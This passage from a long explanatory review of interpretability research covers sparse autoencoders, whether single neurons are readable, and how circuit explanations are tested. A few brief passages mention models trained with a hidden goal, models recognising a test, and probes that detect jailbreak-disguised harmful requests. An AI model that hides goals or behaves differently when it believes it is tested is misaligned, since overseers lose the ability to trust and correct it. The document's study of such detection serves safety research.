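ARC also argues that language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who wants to understand a language model fully practically has to understand these models first. The argument is persuasive if full understanding means a complete account, since that would have to explain how the language model does such tasks. But larger networks may not always be harder to understand. A network with 16 hidden neurons has to fit the task into few neurons, and the version that people can read uses 22. A larger network has more room to keep its computations separate, and Gao's team trained networks with most weights fixed at zero and obtained circuits that people could follow. AlgZoo's smallest models can't settle whether ordinary training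 ever uses that room.

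## Whether sparse autoencoders find a network's real parts

To understand a large model part by part, researchers first need a list of its parts. Sparse autoencoders became a popular way to make one, but the thousands or millions of directions they learn may be by-products of the method rather than the network's own features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls these directions "latents" because researchers have not yet established that they match the model's features.

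### How the method works

An autoencoder is a network that takes in a list of numbers and tries to output the same list. A sparse autoencoder has to do this by way of a much longer list in which nearly every number is zero. In the basic design, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) set out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an encoder turns the activation x into the longer list z, and a decoder uses z to compute an approximation x̂ of the original:

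z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b.

Training sets the matrices E and D and the constants b and c. Each column of D is a direction in the space of activations, and the matching number in z is how much of that direction to add. A latent is therefore a direction together with a rule for when it is active. To interpret a latent, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model what the texts have in common.

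Training minimises the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The reconstruction term, ‖x − x̂‖², is the squared error. The sparsity term is the sum of the numbers in z multiplied by λ, which the researchers choose. The three features that shared two dimensions at 120 degrees show why the loss needs a sparsity term. Their directions sum to zero, so one unit of A produces the same activation as two units of A plus one each of B and C. Both descriptions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but when only A is present, the sparsity term is λ for the correct description and 4λ for the other, so training favours the correct one.

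The sparsity term also pushes every active latent towards zero, which distorts the reconstruction. Later designs avoid this. TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest numbers in z and drop the penalty. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold and sets anything below it to zero, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

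More powerful methods exist for finding sparse descriptions, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these methods might recover information the model itself can't access. They preferred an autoencoder because its encoder works much like a layer of the model.

### The early results

Their 2023 study used a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations, and focused on a dictionary (a learned list of latents) with 4,096. They argued that the typical latent was interpretable, but took no position on whether such features really make up models or are a convenient description. Similar features appeared in different models, which suggested to them that the features were more than an accident of one network. *Sparse Autoencoders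 Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), a parallel study, expressed hope that the method could recover "the network's features".

In 2024, Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of the largest autoencoder's 34 million latents were alive, meaning they had activated at least once in 10 million tokens. Amodei's figure of more than 30 million features therefore probably includes many latents that were almost never active. Gao's team, then at OpenAI, trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and reduced the share of dead latents to 7%.

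### What the reconstructions leave out

If the latents captured everything a layer represents, the model would work equally well with the reconstructions in place of the real activations. When Gao and colleagues made this substitution at one layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network, the model's predictions fell to about the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* acknowledges that the autoencoder misses some of the model's behaviour and that many latents activate with no clear pattern.

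On an older scale, the same autoencoder scored 98.2%. Zero on that scale is the performance of the model with all its activations at that layer replaced by zeros, which is so bad that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The comparison by training compute is more informative, though it can make the damage sound worse than it is. Predictions improve slowly as compute grows, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute is still capable.

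What a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct may not be random noise. Gao and colleagues predicted the error at different autoencoder sizes much better when they assumed that some of it would remain however large the autoencoder became. One possible reason is that activations contain structure that a sparse sum of directions can't express. Larger language models also needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

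Low reconstruction error would not show that an autoencoder has found a network's real parts either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent at a time, by having a latent for every possible activation. It would reveal nothing about the network's structure. Two common measures can also disagree. In Qwen3 models, He and colleagues found that allowing more active latents barely improved the reconstruction of activations but generally improved the model's predictions when the reconstructions replaced them.

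### Different seeds, different features

Another test is to train two autoencoders on the same activations, changing only their random starting weights. If a network has one true set of features and the method finds it, the two dictionaries should match. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired each latent in one dictionary with a counterpart in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a pair as shared if the two latents' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

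In Pythia 160M, a small language model, two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000, the figure was 30%. Training more dictionaries reduced the unmatched share only slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one still appeared in no other. Many of the unmatched latents had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the closest latent in the other dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words. So a second training run may not find a given latent, even if that latent is easy to interpret.

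The amount of overlap depends on how the dictionaries are designed. Dictionaries trained with the original sparsity penalty agreed with each other more than TopK dictionaries did, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries found more than 90% agreement. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a universal list of the features the model uses.

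Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) showed in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the disagreement is less damaging than the percentages suggest. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most latents returned in almost every run or in almost none. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to compensate for their lower activity.

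The unstable latents pointed in different directions from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space. On this account, the region is a property of the network, and the autoencoder determines which directions are used to describe it.

This is good evidence that dictionaries have a core of latents that reliably reappear across runs. But every run used the same text and training objective, either of which could also make a latent reappear. Separating their effects from what the network learned requires a different control.

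### Random networks and random dictionaries

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), gives autoencoders the test that some saliency maps had failed. The researchers replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. A language model wrote an explanation of each sampled latent, then used the explanation to judge whether words marked in new text had actually activated the latent. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, explanations scored about as well for the randomized versions as for the trained one.

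The random networks had learned nothing, but the text they processed was full of patterns. A random network still passes on some information about which word it received, so an autoencoder can find a latent for that word. An explanation such as "responds to the word *river*" is then easy to confirm. When the researchers gave each word a new random representation every time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance.

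A high score therefore can't show that a latent reflects something the network learned. But in the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract features, while those in the random networks kept responding to only one word or a few. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of networks trained on chess games, in which autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

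In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They trained some autoencoders with the encoder or the decoder fixed at its random starting values, and others with the decoder's directions kept close to their starting values. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, these restricted autoencoders scored close to normally trained ones on four standard measures.

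| Measure | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The "partly random" autoencoders could still learn a good deal. In the version whose directions had to stay close to their starting values, each direction could turn until its cosine with the original was 0.8, so training could determine up to 36% of its squared length. The encoder was also free to learn. The results are a serious problem for the measures, which score normal autoencoders only slightly higher, but they don't show that normal autoencoders learn nothing.

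### Tests with known features

Nobody has the correct list of features for a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. Each example combined about 20 of 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, and some directions occurred far more often than others, as features seem to in real models. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another leading design recovered 3 of the 3,200. The method can therefore find nearly all the features when its assumptions hold, but researchers can't tell from the reconstruction error whether it has.

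Sparse autoencoders can miss a network's real parts partly because of their training objective. Suppose a network represents "animal" by one direction and adds a second, perpendicular direction when the animal is a dog. The true dictionary uses both latents for a dog, each with the value 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A dictionary that has "animal" and a single combined direction for "dog that is an animal" uses one latent with the value √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct every example perfectly, so the loss is lower with the combined direction. The "animal" latent is then inactive on dogs, and someone reading the dictionary might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent dogs as animals.

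Researchers call this absorption and had often seen it in practice. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proves more generally that, in an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when one particular other latent is active. Several other oddities of real dictionaries, such as latents that split into ever finer ones as the dictionary grows, follow from the objective in a similar way, so they are poor evidence about how the network organises its concepts.

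But training may not reach the optimum. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data with nested features like "animal" and "dog". None recovered the full set of true features, and none merged them as the theory of the optimum predicts. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their latents typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest true feature. About ten times as many latents were active as should have been. The experiment covered only ten of the 165 planned combinations of settings, so other settings might work better.

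### DeepMind's test on new data

Even an imperfect dictionary might be close enough to the truth to be useful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this in *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks*. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. A linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it might rely on accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. The researchers expected that a probe using only a few latents would pick out the relevant concepts and so work better on new kinds of data.

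They trained both kinds of probe on about 4,000 examples from Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different collections and included different jailbreaks. They also added harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new data, meaning that it would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. A single latent could not fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 latents could, and it also did well on unseen examples of the same kind, but it did clearly worse on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

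To find out why, the researchers trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions. On the new data, these probes scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than probes on the original activations, so the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information. But the researchers could not tell how much of the failure this explained. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few basic concepts, in which case a probe limited to 20 latents would do badly even with a perfect autoencoder. They were no longer sure that they should have expected even an ideal autoencoder to win.

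The autoencoder had also helped the linear probe it was compared with. While preparing the data, the team noticed that one of the best latents for separating the two groups responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed such differences, which a linear probe would presumably have relied on.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports a similar result across many more datasets. Probes built on latents sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. Simple methods could also find the accidental differences in the data. A companion post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, describes how promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative. The probes were tested on concepts that researchers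 could already name and label, so the results are weaker evidence about concepts that nobody has thought to look for.

### What the method has found

The successes of sparse autoencoders are mostly exploratory. They helped researchers find a hidden goal that others had trained into a model, although searching the training data also worked. They also revealed that language models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing mentioned in the text. To find this with a probe, a researcher would have had to suspect it first.

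Discoveries like these don't require the latents to be the network's real parts. A latent only has to suggest an idea that researchers can test in other ways, for example by changing the activation and watching the output. In experiments by He and colleagues, strengthening selected latents made Qwen3 models refuse requests. Such results show that a direction affects the model, but many other directions might too. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026), researchers trained 15 dictionaries on a model that analyses images of the sky and tried to control the same behaviour with each. All 15 worked better than random directions of equal size, but some worked much better than others, and the reconstruction error did not predict which.

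Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) described sparse autoencoders as valuable for studying safety-relevant behaviour, such as signs of distress or of a model recognising a test. It also noted a practical problem with ordinary autoencoders, which describe each token separately and have many latents for grammar or particular words. With 128 latents per token, a 351-token answer produces about 45,000 activations to read.

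*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, by Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), reduces this to 128. The researchers average the model's activations over a whole turn of conversation and train the autoencoder to reconstruct the average. This largely cancels out details that vary from word to word and keeps properties of the whole answer. In one example, they ran the language model Qwen 2.5 7B on a recorded chatbot answer that wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The ordinary autoencoder's main latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged one had a latent for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle.

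Der and colleagues chose their examples by hand, but they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare turn-averaged latents with ordinary ones. It chose the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. It picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% with ordinary ones, which often name specific words. The turn-averaged autoencoder left about 10% of the average activation unexplained, and the ordinary one about 16% of individual activations.

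Both dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, and which is better depends on whether someone wants to know what an answer was like or which words it contained. Also, the researchers calculate the average, and the network may never compute it. A latent for "incorrect answer" could therefore accurately summarize what happened over a turn without being a part that the network uses at any step.

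## Whether single neurons can be read directly

Neurons are certainly parts of the network, whereas a sparse autoencoder's latents may not be. The network computes an activation for each neuron, and later layers use it. Researchers stopped trying to interpret neurons one at a time because most of those they examined made no sense. When Bricken and colleagues had neurons in their one-layer model rated on a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. That same year, an OpenAI project that explained neurons automatically found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

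Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, now thinks such results misled the field. In his October 2026 essay, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters. If he is right, researchers can study a network without first training a second one to untangle it.

### Two famous examples, reread

Much of the early evidence for superposition came from two cases in InceptionV1 that Cammarata had helped to publish. One was the neuron that responded to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese account of the essay, 高 (2026) describes the new reading, in which the neuron detects a V shape. A fox's pointed face, a burst of flame, the tapered front of a car and the spray from a fireboat all activate it.

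On this account, the computer-generated images misled the original researchers. The network's training data contained so many cats and dogs that the image-generating program could raise the neuron's activation by adding whiskers and fur, and people mistook these details for what the neuron detects. Cammarata's team made the program produce images that activate the network much as real photographs do. The team also looked for what drove the neuron most negative and found round things, such as balls, wheels and round faces. The ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so the neuron's output alone would not have revealed this.

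The new reading is simpler than "cats and cars", but it is also broader, since many photographs contain a V somewhere. A good test would be to draw plain V shapes at different angles and widths, as Olah and colleagues did with artificial curves, and check whether the neuron responds to them without any fur or headlights. The explanation also has to account for the neuron's response to cat legs.

The other case was the car signal that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah found this circuit in 2019 and thought the network was storing the car signal among the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that "nothing reads that combination". He says his team traced the circuit with AI agents and switched parts of it off. They concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and directly facing the camera,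 which is true of many dogs and some cars in the training photographs. The signal then continues into separate circuits for recognising cars and dogs.

This correction weakens the case for superposition more than the other one does. If the network had stored a car feature in a combination of neurons, some later neuron should have used that combination, and researchers can check the weights for such a neuron. Cammarata says he never saw another circuit like the car circuit and knows of no second published example. But losing the best-known example doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues found that features overlapped in their small networks when the features were rare enough, and that result doesn't depend on InceptionV1.

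### How a neuron comes to respond to several things

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, it starts responding to related things, and can then extend to things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic. 高 illustrates this with images, where a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers spreads to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

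Under superposition, a network combines features because they rarely occur together, so researchers who know one of a neuron's meanings can infer almost nothing about the others. But if the meanings come from recursive generalization, each is linked to another, and researchers could follow the links.

People are good at inventing links, so a plausible one may not be real. Most people could think of a connection between rapeseed and broccoli (the plants are relatives), and probably between many pairs chosen at random. A better check is the order in which the neuron acquires its meanings during training. If it responded to "diy" before "do it yourself", that supports the explanation, because the order could have contradicted it. Cammarata reports watching neurons develop this way. He also retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and followed the least legible neurons he could find, which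 came to respond to neighbouring subjects. It would help to know how often people also find a plausible path through shuffled lists of meanings.

### A retrained InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues' old network also had almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames the network's design. He applied newer methods for helping deep layers learn, without changing the model's size or training data, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easily interpretable. The result held for versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, while larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

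In a harsher test, Cammarata's team reduced an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Information could not bypass this layer, so the shortage of neurons should have encouraged superposition. But all 10 neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings and did the work of ten earlier curve detectors, and two others responded to circles.

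This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't always produce arbitrary mixtures. But the superposition hypothesis predicts mixtures only where features are rare, not in every crowded layer. Curves and circles appear in a large share of photographs, so the hypothesis predicts little overlap in an early layer of an image model. Language is a harder case, because a language model has to handle an enormous number of rare names, facts and phrases.

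The 99% figure applies to the improved design. The original design still produces deep layers that Cammarata calls messy. His result therefore shows that ordinary engineering can make a network more legible, which is encouraging for newer models but doesn't guarantee that every network will be.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

In language models like Qwen3, a neuron has two sides. It computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and multiplies them after passing the first through a smooth relative of the ReLU called SiLU:

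activation = SiLU(g) × u.

The first factor works as a gate, because it is close to zero when g is strongly negative. When the gate is open, the activation can be positive or negative depending on u, so the neuron either adds its fixed output list, w, to the residual stream or subtracts it. Researchers call the positive and negative sides "poles" and describe each one separately.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He found similar results in larger models, including Kimi K3.

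This result differs sharply from the 1.7% figure, but the studies used different models and tools and counted different things. A pole with one "main" job can also have several minor ones, whereas the 2023 OpenAI project measured how well an explanation predicted the neuron's activations. Counting poles also makes the result look cleaner, because a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one on each side of zero, counts as two clean poles.

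Cammarata acknowledges that the number depends heavily on researchers' choices, such as how weak an activation they count and whether they treat similar idioms in two languages as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The tool was also sometimes misleading because it considered only the preceding text. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have several unrelated functions until the researchers noticed that it was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata included an overall figure partly because early reviewers wanted one, and he warns against treating it as precise.

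### Three tests of neuron descriptions

The companion study by Tigges and colleagues provides firmer measurements, all from one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The MLP layers of this mixture-of-experts model contain many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. The researchers named three results that would have counted against reading single neurons: the neurons rarely have an identifiable role, their strongest activations have nothing in common, or their descriptions are too vague to predict anything.

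They first checked how many activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero for each token. The model's loss, which measures the error in its predictions, rose by only 2.9%. A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the model would typically give the correct next token about 6% less probability. So ignoring the weak activations loses fairly little on average. But an average over ordinary text is weak evidence about rare behaviour, and the test doesn't establish that anyone can read the remaining activations.

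inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 models. Tigges and colleagues had kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, but they had left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted its neurons too, the share that stayed active rose from about 8% to 18%. Ranking all the neurons together brought it down to 12% for the same loss.

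In the four families of ordinary models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
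| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

inneratom-ai also found that experts' neurons can look more selective than they are. The router sends each expert only certain tokens, so its neurons may seem specialised because they see so little variety. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering program sorted the tokens instead. This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

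Tigges and colleagues then traced what activated each neuron and how later parts of the model used its output, and grouped the results into modes, or distinct roles. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for "tornado". They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but found that the number of modes was small.

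AI agents wrote a description of each neuron studied, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways. In the easiest test, a model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Even a description as vague as "places in the western United States" would do well on this test for the Colorado neuron, because few random passages mention any such place. Testing it on passages about Utah and Wyoming would show whether the description was precise.

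A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers switched the neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put the simulated values in its place. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, a typical description undid 73% of the damage that the best possible simulation could undo. The test is close to the one Gao recommends for explanations of features, and a vague description would do badly on it. But it leaves out weaker activations, and it replaces only one neuron while the rest of the model runs normally. If researchers replaced every neuron at once, the errors could build up from layer to layer.

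The agents also used the descriptions to write new text, and some of it activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A wrong description would be very unlikely to lead to such text, but an incomplete one could. For example, text about Colorado could activate a neuron that strongly even if the description left out tornadoes.

### What a neuron adds

Another way to interpret a neuron is to look at its effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026) took this approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project for Anthropic's Fellows Program. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron made the word "John" more likely. An automated description of when the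 neuron activates did not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap read outputs this way using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, the lens estimates how a small change in the residual stream would affect the words the model is disposed to produce, averaged over many positions in many texts. Applying it to a neuron's output list gives the words the neuron promotes. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

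That figure is low for an effect we would expect from superposition, and it helps explain why neurons looked so confusing when researchers studied only what activated them. It also has a narrow meaning. A neuron always adds some multiple of the same list, so it can switch from one concept to an unrelated one only by changing sign, and it would not then be adding both at once. The figure also depends on how well the lens works. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some text positions give very noisy readings that corrupt the lens's average, and that a corrected version more reliably found the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning.

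Shone and Dunlap tested two other old objections to reading single neurons. Researchers had found that representations seem to change from layer to layer, which would make neurons hard to compare, and that facts are spread over many neurons. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They confirmed that facts are spread out, since they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a person could still make sense of them.

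In Part 2, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their descriptions and outputs and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had also done worse than simple trained classifiers. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. Unlike autoencoders and classifiers, they require no extra training.

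### Whether the descriptions hold on other text

Researchers who describe a neuron usually start with the passages that activate it most, but they can find these only in the text they search. This is why the BERT neuron that Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues studied in 2021 seemed to have a different meaning in each dataset. If a neuron responds to several things, a collection of news articles may contain only one of them and a collection of novels only another. Researchers would then find a clear but different meaning in each collection, and they couldn't tell from either one alone that their description was incomplete.

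testingthewaters raises the same concern about the Goodfire studies and proposes harder material. It includes patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, nonsense, odd tokens known to make models behave strangely, system prompts and jailbreaks. These matter because people want interpretability to warn them about behaviour they have not yet seen. The post also suggests a simple standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

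Tigges and colleagues' custom-written text partly answers this concern, since the agents went beyond the collection they had searched. But the description guided their search, and finding what a description leaves out requires searching where it predicts no activity. Tracing the circuits around a neuron is more promising because the weights that feed into it don't depend on the text researchers choose, although the activations that show which weights matter still do.

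### Objections from other researchers

Several prominent researchers were unconvinced by the October essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Potts considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it made none of the underlying problems easier. The November studies weakened the first criticism. The second still holds to the extent that the hard problems concern what neurons do together.

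Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. This is compatible with understanding over 90% of neurons, because the two figures measure different things. ARC wants explanations that let researchers accurately estimate a model's performance from its weights, and a list of one-line neuron labels would not allow this even if every label were correct.

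Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) also reports that he thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely. His team already expected networks to contain some legible structure and a long tail of messier rules. Neurons that are clear when strongly active and vague when weakly active would fit that expectation quite well.

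A more specific objection is that the difficulty may lie outside the neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) agrees with Cammarata that superposition is unlikely in these neurons, because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also points to a method that splits a model's weights into components and finds fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons, which suggests that the components don't need to share neurons. But she expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, so the neurons' outputs have to overlap there. If she is right, people could read each neuron and still have trouble working out which earlier neurons had activated it.

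### What a complete set of descriptions would explain

The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, according to inneratom-ai's figures. Even if researchers could correctly describe each neuron in one line, the descriptions would fill about 33,000 pages at 40 lines per page. To see how the model chose a single token, a person would need to read the descriptions of the 286,000 neurons that matter for it, which would take about 400 hours at five seconds each. A computer could sort the neurons and show only the most important, but the reader would then need good reasons to trust the selection.

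The descriptions would also leave out attention and the weights that connect the model's parts. Shone and Dunlap's work on facts shows why the weights matter. A person might know that forty neurons all represent something related to Paris without knowing how many would have to be switched off before the model gave the wrong capital of France.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Cammarata himself regards the importance of combinations of neurons as an open question. A list of neuron descriptions explains much of a model that mostly uses neurons singly, but if the model relies on particular patterns across hundreds of neurons, the list can describe each neuron without explaining what they do together. Researchers can investigate this by looking for the small groups of neurons, or circuits, that carry out a given behaviour. inneratom-ai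 credits the research group Transluce with showing in November 2025 that such circuits can be sparse and faithful to the model.

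## How explanations of circuits are tested and how they fail

A circuit is a claim about cause and effect, so researchers test it by interfering with the network. The best-studied example is a circuit for choosing a name, which Gao compared with his team's much smaller circuits. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences that repeat one of two names. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

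Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Wang and colleagues measured the model's preference by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of sentences.

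### The name-picking circuit

The researchers found the circuit by swapping activations between prompts, a technique usually called activation patching. They ran the model on a sentence about Mary and John and on a matching sentence with three different names, which has no single right answer. They then reran the first sentence, replacing one attention head's output with its output on the second. If the preference for Mary fell, that head had been carrying information that helped the model pick her.

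A head can affect the answer directly or through later heads. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues sent a head's swapped output to one chosen later part of the model and its original output to the rest. They started with the heads that affected the answer directly, then looked for the heads that affected those, and continued back towards the input, identifying 26 heads in total.

| Heads | Number | What they do |
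|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads | 9 | Detect that "John" has appeared before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers are switched off |

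The researchers also tested the roles of individual heads. They calculated what each name mover would output if it attended only to one name. More than 95% of the time, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most. For an average head, the figure was below 20%.

The procedure is to find the names, discard any that are repeated and output the one that is left. The researchers used this description to find a way to fool the model, by repeating the right name too. When they put a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The model clearly relies on repetition, but it must use something else as well, because the procedure as stated would discard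 both names and the model still preferred the right one about 77% of the time.

The account also leaves out the MLP layers. Switching off any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but switching off all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs' role to later work and could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

### Faithfulness scores

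To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Suppose that the full model's preference for the right name is 3.0, that it is 2.6 when only the circuit is intact, and that it is 0.2 when everything is ablated. The circuit's faithfulness is then

(2.6 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 2.4 / 2.8 ≈ 86%.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this formula. Wang and colleagues instead divided the circuit's preference by the full model's, and got 87%. This simpler score also counts whatever the model can do without the circuit. If the fully ablated model had a preference of 2.0 in the example, the simpler score would still be 87%, but the adjusted score would fall to 0.6 / 1.0, or 60%.

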